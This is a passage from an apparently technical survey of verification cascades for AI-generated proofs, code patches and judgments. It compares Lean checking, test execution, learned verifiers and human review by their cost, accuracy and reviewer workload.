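| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.7% | 33.0% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 49.7% | 48.2% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Safe beat the PRM alone by 0.6 to 2.7 points. For the two Llama models, adding a second learned score to the PRM gave more than half of that improvement. The evidence that Lean helps is stronger for DeepSeek-Math, where Safe beat the two learned scores by 2.3 points. Safe made roughly four to eight times as many model calls per step as a PRM.

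Ospanov and colleagues later gave Safe the same translator and prover as HERMES. This raised Safe's average on AIME with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 46.7% to 52.7%, still far below the 74.7% for HERMES. The timing of the checks probably explains part of the gap. Safe can only choose among five finished solutions, so it fails if all of them are wrong, while HERMES can correct a mistake before the model builds on it.

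### Checking many answers to one problem

If a model proposes eight different answers to one problem, the eight Lean statements differ only in the answer. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) uses this to avoid translating the whole problem eight times. Its method, BASE, first translates the problem with the solver's preferred answer. If the result doesn't compile, BASE tries the next answer, and continues until a statement compiles. It then substitutes the other answers into that statement.

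Simple text replacement works when the answer appears in Lean exactly as in the solution. It fails for an answer such as 3√13, which becomes `3 * Real.sqrt 13` in Lean. For these cases, a small trained model finds the part of the statement that depends on the answer and writes a short program to convert the other answers. The model runs once per problem, however many answers there are. BASE needed 1.2 to 1.7 full translations per problem instead of eight.

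BASE returns the solver's highest-ranked answer whose statement compiles, normally without searching for a proof, and a false statement can also compile. It was more accurate than separate translation in all twelve combinations of solver and benchmark, by 0.7 to 23.3 percentage points. Most of that gain probably comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. The statement for the correct answer compiled in 67% to 88% of cases with separate translation and in 96% to 100% with BASE. When nearly every statement compiles, BASE will usually return the solver's first choice, so comparing BASE with always taking that choice would be a fairer test of the compilation check.

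With a proof search added, BASE selected a correct answer for only 4% to 31% of problems, because the prover had one attempt per statement. The prover also completed proofs for about 7% of wrong answers, which means that their translations were unfaithful. Because most candidates are wrong, even this rate can produce more proofs of wrong answers than of correct ones. If one of eight answers is correct, and the prover succeeds on 30% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, it would produce an average of 0.30 proofs of correct answers and 0.49 proofs of wrong ones per problem.

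The reduction in translations doesn't depend on this selection rule. Feng and Shi added their method to an existing system that uses proofs, a check of meaning and majority voting. On MATH-500, the number of translations fell from 4,000 to 689, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.6%, compared with 88.2%. With a shared statement, a reviewer also has only one translation of the problem to read. But if that translation is wrong, the error affects the check of every answer.

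### Which systems use a confidence score

None of these Lean systems uses a learned verifier's uncertainty to decide which cases get an exact check.

| System | What gets checked | How the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES, by Ospanov and colleagues | Steps the model considers critical | Instructions in a prompt |
| Safe, by Liu and colleagues | Every step except those the translator considers obvious | Instructions in a prompt |
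| Magenta, by Leang and colleagues | Every answer | No selection |
| BASE, by Feng and Shi | Candidate answers | The solver's ranking sets the order, without a cut-off |

A limited search found no published system that sends only a PRM's low-confidence steps to Lean. In the closest match, *ConfSpec* (2026), a small model checks reasoning steps and passes those below a confidence threshold to a larger model. The larger model is a better judge but not an exact checker.

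Many PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, while Lean checks whether a step follows from earlier ones. A cascade that combined the two would have to account for this difference. A true but unhelpful step can get a low PRM score, and after a mistake, later steps may all get low scores even if each follows correctly from the one before. Sending every such step to Lean would waste checks. Starting with the step where the score first falls sharply would probably be better, but this needs testing.

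### How many steps to check at a time

A simpler way to save checks is to verify several steps together. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the cost of doing this when a model writes a solution in blocks. After each block of k steps, a checker accepts the whole block or sends the model back to its beginning. If each step takes one model call and has an independent chance ε of being wrong, a block is correct with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The model therefore needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average, each costing k calls plus the price c of a check. For a solution of n steps, the expected total is

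(n/k)(k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The table applies this formula to 20 steps with a check that takes as much compute as five model calls. The last column also accounts for failed proof searches, which the formula leaves out. It assumes that the prover succeeds on 87% of correct steps, that a block passes only if the prover succeeds on every step in it, and that the model rewrites any block that doesn't pass.

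| Steps per check | 2% error per step | 10% error per step | 2% error and failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 133 | 141 |
| 2 | 73 | 86 | 96 |
| 4 | 49 | 69 | 85 |
| 5 | 44 | 68 | 89 |
| 10 | 37 | 86 | 148 |
| 20 | 37 | 206 | 607 |

At a 2% error rate, checking every ten steps takes less than a third as much work as checking every step, and the best block length is about 13 steps. If the model makes more mistakes, long blocks force it to rewrite too much correct work, and the best length drops to about five. Failed proof searches also reduce the best length, to four in the table even at a 2% error rate.

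The original formula assumes a perfect checker that always returns the right verdict and uses the same number of calls for a block of any length. Lean is unlikely to meet the second condition, since a longer block usually needs a harder proof. If the number of calls rises in proportion to the number of steps, checking each step separately again takes the fewest calls. At five calls per step, the total would be 122 calls for single steps and 147 for blocks of ten.

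Zhao and colleagues also analyse checkers that run after every step and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the model rewrites the step until a Lean pipeline accepts it. If the pipeline accepts 7% of wrong steps and fails to prove 13% of correct ones, about 0.16% of accepted steps are wrong. A 20-step solution then contains an error about 3% of the time, compared with 33% without checks. Requiring two independent checks would reduce the risk much further, but a second check that reuses a mistranslated statement will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

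The team tested the original formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, which a short program could check perfectly. When they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the intervals that minimized total calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. But the model's error rate varied sharply from step to step. In a real solution, it would therefore make sense to check more often in the difficult parts, which fixed intervals do not allow.

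## Sending programs to test execution

A computer can run a program as it is, so an exact check requires no translation. But the time and setup required for tests vary enormously. Running a few tests on a short program can take less time than processing it with a reward model, while the full test suite of a large software project takes far longer and requires an environment with all of the project's dependencies. The best order for the checks therefore depends on the kind of program.

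### Ordering checks by what they remove

Suppose a program has to pass two checks. Check A takes time a per program and removes a share r of the programs it receives, while check B takes time b and removes a share s. Running A first takes a + (1 − r)b per program on average, and running B first takes b + (1 − s)a. Running A first is faster when r/a is greater than s/b, so the cascade should start with the check that removes more programs per unit of time.

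The table applies this rule to the CodeContests measurements by Orlanski and colleagues for programs from a 7-billion-parameter generator. The shares are approximate because the paper gives them as shares of tokens, not of programs.

| Check | Time per program | Share removed | Programs removed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | 0.16 ms | 0.8% | 47 |
| Linter (a tool that looks for likely errors in the text) | 3.3 ms | 5.4% | 16 |
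| First test | 7.6 ms | 88.9% | 117 |
| First ten tests | 8.3 ms | 93.4% | 113 |
| Full test suite | 339 ms | under 100% | under 3 |

A single test should therefore go first, even though a syntax check takes about a fiftieth of the time. The rule assumes that a check removes the same share of programs wherever it comes in the order, which is not true of these two checks. A program with a syntax error also fails its first test, so a syntax check after the test removes no more programs. A syntax check before the test takes 0.16 ms per program and saves an average of 0.06 ms of testing, so the cascade can leave it out.

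The smaller of the two reward models in the study takes 19 ms per program. If it rejected 40% of programs, it would remove 21 per second, so it should also come after the first test. In a large software project, running the learned verifier first can be faster. Suppose it takes 2 seconds per candidate and rejects 40%, while the test suite takes 300 seconds and rejects 60%. Running the learned verifier first takes an average of 182 seconds per candidate, compared with about 301 seconds if the tests run first. The same programs survive in either order, so the order affects the total time but not the number of correct programs that the learned verifier rejects.

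### Ten tests, then a reward model

Orlanski and colleagues tested several such sequences, which they call staged verification, on four Python benchmarks. The generator wrote 128 candidates for each problem, and ORMs of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters ranked them. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short functions. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy, the chance that the top-ranked program among 64 randomly chosen candidates is correct. In the table, "Vote" means choosing the most common program among those that passed the most tests.

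| Method | CodeContests | Programs per second (CodeContests) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no tests | 2.55% | 64,778 | 84.21% | 66.36% |
| 1.5B ORM alone | 6.34% | 22.5 | 81.37% | 69.70% |
| One test, then vote | 15.72% | 132 | 87.62% | 76.07% |
| One test, then 1.5B ORM | 16.86% | 58.4 | 85.98% | 77.04% |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.12% | 121 | 92.46% | 86.06% |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B ORM | 18.06% | 65.8 | 90.05% | 86.57% |
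| Full suite | 20.69% | 2.95 | 95.97% | 90.04% |

The fourth benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school word problems with a single number to check, so the team could not run a subset of the tests. On this benchmark, the larger ORM alone reached 87.05%, compared with 83.28% for a vote.

On CodeContests, running ten tests and then the larger ORM was 22 times as fast as running the full test suite and reached 87% of its accuracy. Replacing the ORM with a vote almost doubled the speed and lowered accuracy by 0.94 percentage points, or fewer than two of the roughly 165 problems. Compared with the vote, the ORM raised accuracy by 0.51 points on MBPP and lowered it by 2.41 points on HumanEval.

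The vote on CodeContests was also easy to beat. It counts two programs as the same only if their text matches after automatic formatting, and on average about 127 of the 128 candidates were different. Voting was therefore close to an arbitrary choice among the survivors. On HumanEval, only about 101 candidates were different, so more programs matched, which may explain why the vote did better than the ORM there. In addition, the ORMs were trained on problems from CodeContests and GSM8K but not from the other two benchmarks. The case for the ORM is somewhat better with a stronger generator. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on CodeContests after ten tests was 25.83% with a vote and 28.10% with the larger ORM.

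At January 2026 cloud prices, checking 100,000 CodeContests programs cost $0.63 to $0.69 with one to ten tests and a vote, $1.30 to $2.40 with tests and an ORM, and $28 with the full suite. The full suite's higher cost may come partly from its longer time limit rather than its larger number of tests. It gave each program 30 seconds, compared with 3 seconds in the short test run, so a program stuck in a loop could run up to ten times as long.

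Orlanski and colleagues suggest, as future work, running a few tests on every program and then the full suite on the survivors. If survivors take as long to test as the average program, this would process about 33 programs per second and cost about $2.60 per 100,000, with nearly the same accuracy as the full suite alone. The actual speed would probably be lower because survivors don't fail early, but for short programs this still looks like a better use of money than letting an ORM make the final choice. The ORM could still rank the survivors, so that the cascade runs the full suite on the most promising one first and stops when a program passes.

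The team drew random subsets of tests and ran them on programs from two smaller generators. The choice of tests made little difference, as subsets of the same size usually differed by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The paper reports "false positive" rates of 80% to 86% after one test and 51% to 60% after ten. One test removes a large share of programs, which is compatible with these rates only if they refer to the share of passing programs that are wrong. On that reading, more than half of the programs that passed ten tests were still incorrect.

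### Small bugs in well-structured programs

In the earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct number, a correct program can return `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, while the faulty one returns `sorted(nums)[-2]`. The two look almost the same, so an ORM could easily give both a high score.

To find out how common such errors are, Orlanski and colleagues checked how the larger ORM had ranked the programs that each filter removed, from 1 (best) to 128 (worst). Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 96.72, so the ORM had already ranked most of them low. Programs that failed the tests had an average rank of 65.29, close to the middle.

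The second figure is hard to interpret for a benchmark like CodeContests. When tests remove more than 90% of the candidates, the average rank of those removed has to be near the middle, however good the ORM is. The averages across benchmarks are more informative. Ten tests removed about half of the candidates, with an average rank of 83 under the larger ORM and 78 under the smaller one. A perfect ranking would have given about 96 and a random one about 64. The ORMs ranked many wrong programs low, but they ranked many others above correct ones.

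The team also looked for patterns in programs that the ORM ranked in its top 16 but that failed the first test. Loops starting with `while len(x)` were 46 times as common in these programs as in correct ones, arithmetic with very large integers was 40 times as common, and calls to `.remove()` inside a loop were 22 times as common. These patterns don't always cause the failure, and may just be typical of weaker programs. For example, Python's integers do not overflow, and `while len(x) > 0` is just a longer way to write `while x`.

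A clearer example is using `/` in place of `//`. In Python, `11 // 2` is 5, but `11 / 2` is 5.5, which cannot be a list index. Programs with this mistake made up 2.9% of all candidates and 3.4% of the ORM's top 16, so the ORM did not rank them lower for it.

Ficek and colleagues found that code reward models were better at identifying the best program than the worst, while tests written by a language model were good at both. On a benchmark derived from HumanEval, ten such tests ranked the best program first for 79.1% of problems and the worst program last for 80.7%. A reward model of the same size as the language model, 32 billion parameters, ranked the best program first for 77.4% and the worst last for 53.5%.

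### Combining tests and learned verifiers for coding agents

A coding agent working on a software project submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A system choosing among several patches for a SWE-bench Verified task cannot use the hidden tests used to judge whether a patch is correct. It can run the project's existing tests, called *regression tests*, which show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. It can also run new tests that a model writes from the task description.

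Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combined such test runs with a learned verifier. Their agent made 26 attempts at each task, and the system chose among the patches as follows:

1. A verifier with 14 billion parameters reads each attempt, including the agent's comments and the patch, and estimates the probability that it is correct. Only the n attempts with the highest scores continue.
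2. The system runs the regression tests on these patches and keeps those that pass the most.
3. It runs the new tests on the remaining patches. Each patch's final score is the number of new tests it passes plus the verifier's score, and the patch with the highest total wins.

The verifier's score is between 0 and 1, so in step 3 it only breaks ties. A patch that passes eight tests and has a verifier score of 0.7 gets a total of 8.7. It ranks above a patch that passes eight tests and has a verifier score of 0.4, but below any patch that passes nine.

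This combination solved 51.0% of the tasks, compared with 43.7% for test runs alone and 42.8% for the learned verifier alone. Combining the verifier with regression tests but not the new tests solved 47.4%. Leaving out the first step lowered the full combination's result to 49.8%, probably because the system then ran bad tests on more of the weak patches.

The tests and the learned verifier complement each other because they have different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The learned verifier can separate tied patches, but it relies partly on what the agent wrote about its own work, which may be wrong. In one incorrect attempt, it gave great weight to the agent's comment that the fix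 worked. However, the verifier's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the patch, which suggests that the rest of the attempt contains useful evidence.

Later systems have used a similar combination or improved the learned verifier. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that solved 42.2% of the tasks in a single attempt and 59% when the system chose among several attempts. The system used both kinds of verifier to choose, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *DeepSWE-Preview Sets a New Standard for Open Source Coding Agents*. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads the whole attempt and runs no tests. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a verifier that predicts a test report without running the program. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had one model explore the project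 and write a checklist for the task, and a second model grade each patch against it.

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The last column gives the upper limit, which is the percentage of tasks with at least one correct patch among the candidates.

| Study and generator | Candidates | Single attempt | Tests alone | Learned verifier alone | Both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
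| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Together AI | up to 16 | 42.2 | – | – | 59 | 71.0 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 | – | 51.4 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 | – | 65.6 |
| *SWE-World* | 8 | 55.0 | – | 68.2 | – | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6 | – | 62.0 | – | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0 | – | 74.6 | – | – |

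The final percentages are a poor way to compare the verifiers because the generators differ. A fairer measure is the share each method achieved of the possible improvement from a single attempt to the upper limit. Jain and colleagues' combination achieved 55%, and their two methods achieved 28% and 31% separately. The checklists achieved 56% and 63% without running any tests on the patches. A good learned verifier may therefore do as well as a weaker verifier combined with tests. But Raghavendra and colleagues compared checklists and tests as alternatives, so their results don't show how much tests would add to a checklist.

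Success at choosing the best patch is also a poor guide to whether a verifier's scores suit fixed cut-offs. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on different mixes of correct and incorrect attempts. With twice as many correct as incorrect attempts, the chosen patches solved 62.0% of the tasks and the expected calibration error was 0.080. With eight times as many incorrect as correct attempts, the chosen patches solved 60.2%, but the calibration error was 0.349. The difference would matter little to a system that only picks the top patch, but a cascade that escalates uncertain patches would often select the wrong patches for testing.

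### The cost of each extra candidate

For coding agents, producing candidates costs more than checking them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) attributes this to the many tool calls, long inputs and repeated program runs in each attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of making three full attempts and having the agent's own model choose among them. With MiniMax-M2.7, this cost 3.5 times as much as a single attempt. The three attempts account for 3.0 of that, so judging each candidate cost about 17% as much as producing it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figure was 40%.

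In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues solved more tasks by using extra runs to write tests than by using them for additional attempts. Raising the number of attempts per task from 16 to 21 increased the share of tasks solved from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead increased it to 49.3%, and those runs are usually much cheaper. The paper doesn't give a price per candidate for either option.

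Some systems try to avoid the cost of full attempts. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts, which lowered costs by up to 17.4% compared with starting over each time. Zou and colleagues instead check the agent's work during a single attempt. A small verifier scores each action the agent proposes, such as an edit or a command. The agent carries out the action if the score is high enough. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives, and the same verifier chooses among them. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost relative to an ordinary single attempt.

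| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no verifier | 75.47%; 1.00× | 72.60%; 1.00× |
| Choice among three full attempts | 75.85%; 3.50× | 74.30%; 4.19× |
| Choice among three actions at every step | 76.40%; 2.26× | 72.53%; 2.03× |
| Choice only at low-scoring steps | 77.20%; 1.09× | 74.27%; 1.13× |

The last method considered alternatives at fewer than 4% of the steps but matched or outperformed the methods that used more compute. However, it improved on a single attempt by less than two percentage points, and the MiniMax baseline alone varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The team also chose the MiniMax cut-off using 202 of the 500 test tasks and did not count the compute used by the small verifier. The choice of cut-off is less of a concern for the DeepSeek result, because the team did not tune that cut-off separately for each verifier.

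This is the closest of these coding systems to a cascade based on uncertainty, since a low score triggers more work, but that work is another learned judgment rather than an exact check. Running relevant tests at the low-scoring steps would be a natural next experiment, especially near the end of an attempt. In a preliminary study, the system solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the cost of a single attempt when it considered alternatives only as the agent was finishing its work, and 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost when it considered them at every step.

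Another way to save money is to predict test results without setting up the project. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), language models judged whether a patch was equivalent to the reference fix. A single call matched the actual test results in 80% to 87% of cases. This could help with training on old tasks, but a new task has no reference fix to compare with.

### What passing every test leaves open

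A program can pass a set of correct tests and still fail on other inputs, and a patch can fix one symptom of a bug instead of its cause. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on their checklists. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed checklist items useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. It judged the other 46% of little use, for example because the checklist demanded one particular solution. No person checked GPT-5's judgments, so they are better evidence that such patches deserve review than of how many are wrong.

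A program prover checks a property for all inputs, and a bounded model checker checks every possible run up to a fixed length. Either is worth using when a mistake would be serious and the property is short enough to state precisely. The proof covers only what someone has specified. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the prover checks a separate small program, while ordinary tests check the actual patch. Even compilers with formal proofs can contain unverified code and specifications of their own, so Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, still tests them.

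## Sending cases to human reviewers

Some cases need human reviewers because they have no tests to run and no formal statement to prove. A research proof may rely on theory that Lean's library lacks, and tests can't measure how easy a change to a program will be to maintain. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on the FirstProof problems is hard to establish without expert review. People also have to judge whether a result answers the intended question.

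### Thresholds from a labelled sample

Jung and colleagues developed a way to set thresholds so that a model judge agrees with people at a guaranteed rate. The judge compares two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predicts which one people would prefer.

The method measures confidence with *simulated annotators*. It prompts the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different person, and averages the probabilities that the judge gives each text. If the five imitated people disagree, the average moves towards 0.5. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this lowered GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random preferences lowered it to 0.113, so most of the gain did not depend on imitating real people.

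To choose a threshold, the method uses about 500 cases with human labels:

1. It starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above it.
2. It calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, with 90% confidence.
3. If that limit is within the operator's target, it tries a slightly lower threshold. At the first failure, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

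Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. A threshold passes with up to 14 disagreements (7%) if 200 labelled cases score above it, but with no more than one if only 50 do. The fixed order matters because testing many thresholds separately would give unsafe ones many chances to pass by luck. Here, an unsafe threshold can be selected only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 10%.

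In the cascade, the cheapest judge goes first, and each judge passes cases where its confidence is below its threshold to a more expensive one. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict, and an operator can send the case to a person. Once set, the thresholds stay fixed, unlike those in Selective Strong Verification, so the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on some chatbots' answers and tested them on others', the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs.

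### Agreement, coverage and cost

The table gives results for summaries (TL;DR) and chatbot answers (ChatArena), each averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. The method is designed to meet its guarantee in at least 90% of these runs. Costs include only calls to OpenAI's models and are relative to calling GPT-4 once per case, which counts as 1.

| Promised agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that kept the promise | Cost |
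|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, TL;DR | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | – |
| 90%, TL;DR | GPT-4, threshold without the statistical test | 57.7% | 47.5% | – |
| 85%, ChatArena | Cascade, five simulated annotators | 63.2% | 91.0% | 2.85 |
| 85%, ChatArena | Cascade, one simulated annotator | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.66 |
| 80%, ChatArena | Cascade, one simulated annotator | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.22 |
| 80%, ChatArena | Cascade without GPT-4 | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.13 |
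| 80%, ChatArena | GPT-4 alone | 100% | 13.9% | 1.00 |

Leaving out the statistical test raised coverage by only two percentage points, and the guarantee then failed in more than half of the runs. Using five simulated annotators instead of one added about two points of coverage but cost over four times as much, so one is usually enough for a cascade on this kind of data.

The savings look smaller once human work is included. With an 85% target and one simulated annotator, the cascade leaves 391,000 of every million cases undecided, and people would have to judge them. These cases are also harder for people. On ChatArena, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90.2% on the others, so a single reviewer's verdict is less reliable on the cases that the cascade escalates.

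All these labels are preferences, so the guarantee does not cover correctness. A judge can agree with 90% of readers about which summary is better even if both summaries misstate the post. The same procedure could use experts' verdicts on proofs as labels, but it would then guarantee agreement with the experts even where they are wrong. Collecting 500 expert verdicts would also be expensive.

### A re-test with newer judges

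Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the test with two cascades of open models, both ending with GPT-OSS-120B. The first began with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the second with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. The target was again to be met in at least 90% of runs, this time at 85% agreement. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached 85%, first with simulated annotators and then with their proposed replacement, a trained confidence score.

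| Dataset | First cascade | Second cascade |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8%; 94.8% | 72.8%; 82.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2%; 92.7% | 74.0%; 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6%; 79.2% | 59.0%; 64.3% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 46.9%; 51.6% | 37.0%; 42.8% |

With simulated annotators, the guarantee held as often as promised in only two of the eight tests. Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that agreement rises with confidence, which failed for Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, for example. Chance may account for part of the shortfall, because each run measured agreement on a limited test sample, where even a sound threshold can produce agreement slightly below 85%, but chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 37%.

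The trained score did better in every test, but it too reached 90% in only two. It requires about 3,000 additional labelled examples per dataset. It also takes 155 prompts per case instead of 5, because the judge is given every combination of each person's five examples. Before relying on either method, an operator should split the labelled data repeatedly, as both studies did, and count how often the guarantee holds.

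### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Mathematical proofs give reviewers something firmer to judge than preferences. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent on the 700 problems then marked "open" in the database of Erdős problems. The agent is called Aletheia, like the unrelated study of code verifiers mentioned earlier. It wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language and checked them with its own learned verifier, and people then graded the ones that passed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the counts:

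| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the agent's verifier passed | 212 |
| Solutions people could grade as correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 4 |

The verifier cut the reviewers' reading by 70%, but 137 of the 200 graded solutions (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields first screened the solutions quickly and left 27 for specialists. The team could not have graded all 700 attempts, so the study gives no false rejection rate for the verifier. Grading a random sample of the 488 attempts it rejected could have provided an estimate.

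Another 50 solutions were valid but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms. For example, "convolution" and "completeness" each have more than one standard meaning, and the agent's instructions did not include the definitions on the database's website. Adding them would be easy. In other cases, the website or Erdős had misstated the problem, so the agent could solve the problem as written without solving the intended one.

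Of the 13 meaningful answers, five were solutions the agent found in the literature, and four were rediscoveries of published results. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem. The experts spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the proofs, and the number of apparently new results fell from nine to four during the search. Formal verification would not have helped with this search or with the misread questions.

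These figures are a better measure of the reviewers' workload than of the agent's ability. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

### How many reviews each valid solution takes

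The reviewers in the Erdős study received about 16 solutions for every meaningful answer. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, derive this workload from the quality of the filter. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, u the share of invalid candidates that still reach reviewers, and v the share of valid ones that do. The number of reviews per valid solution is

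1 + (1 − p)u / (pv).

When valid solutions are rare, u has a large effect. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to remove as many invalid ones as possible.

Their filter, OSVerify, divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has a model suggest specific errors in each. It then uses a second prompt, repeated 16 times, to check whether each suggested error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. It rejects the solution if enough answers confirm any one error. The idea is that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one.

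The table shows the formula applied to their results with GPT-OSS-120B on research-level proofs from FirstProof, assuming that 5% of candidates are valid. The filters keep at least 95% of the valid solutions.

| Filter | Invalid solutions that reach reviewers | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| Vote among 16 verdicts on the whole solution | 64.1% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 42.0% | 9.4 |
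| OSVerify with extra training | 37.7% | 8.5 |

The team deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each cut-off using the same solutions it tested on. Even so, the best filter leaves reviewers reading more than seven invalid solutions for each valid one.

### Manuscripts without formal proofs

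In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, only some of them with Lean proofs. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader mainly has to check the formal statement, but otherwise someone has to read the whole argument. If half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof and an expert needed two days to read each of those, reading them all would take one person about three working years. Experts would still need to check whether the results are new, whether or not there is a Lean proof.

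OpenAI had done more of this work itself for an earlier, much smaller release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped formalize the proofs in Lean and take responsibility for their correctness. Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warned in September 2026 that publishing machine-written solutions without verifying them can shift substantial work onto other mathematicians.

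Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mathematical mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections, so these errors were less serious than the flaws in most of the Erdős solutions. But the preprints still needed checking, because readers who relied on an incorrect intermediate statement could have carried the error into their own work.

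The number of such results can grow much faster than the number of experts. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 attempts at open problems from research papers, and its results also need human assessment. If a filter passed 30% of the attempts, as in the Erdős study, reviewers would receive about 1,150 solutions.

### Review capacity sets the thresholds

Suppose a cascade handles 100 cases a day and escalates 35, but its reviewers can clear only 20. The backlog grows by 15 cases a day and reaches 300 after 20 working days, when a new case waits 15 working days for a verdict. Reviewers still clear only 20 cases a day, however carefully the operator chose the original thresholds.

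The operator can instead choose which 20 cases to send by raising the price of a check in the two-threshold rule. In the opening example, doubling the price would narrow the range of escalated scores from 0.1–0.9 to 0.2–0.8. If that removes the 15 extra cases, and the scores are calibrated, the cascade will get about two of those 15 wrong each day. The operator can compare the harm from those two mistakes with another reviewer's pay.

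Random audits use the same reviewers. If the operator escalates x uncertain cases a day and audits 10% of the confident ones, x + 0.1(100 − x) can be at most 20, which leaves room for only 11 uncertain cases. Halving the audit rate makes room for about 16, but measuring errors among the confident cases then takes twice as long. The operator should also plan for slightly fewer than 20 reviews a day, because reviewers cannot use spare time on a quiet day to clear cases that arrive later.

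### What happened when code outgrew its reviewers

Software companies already face this problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

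The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied on automated review to make up the difference:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

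Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout but approved about twice as many without comment. A cascade that counted every approval as an expert verdict would therefore have overstated how much checking was done.

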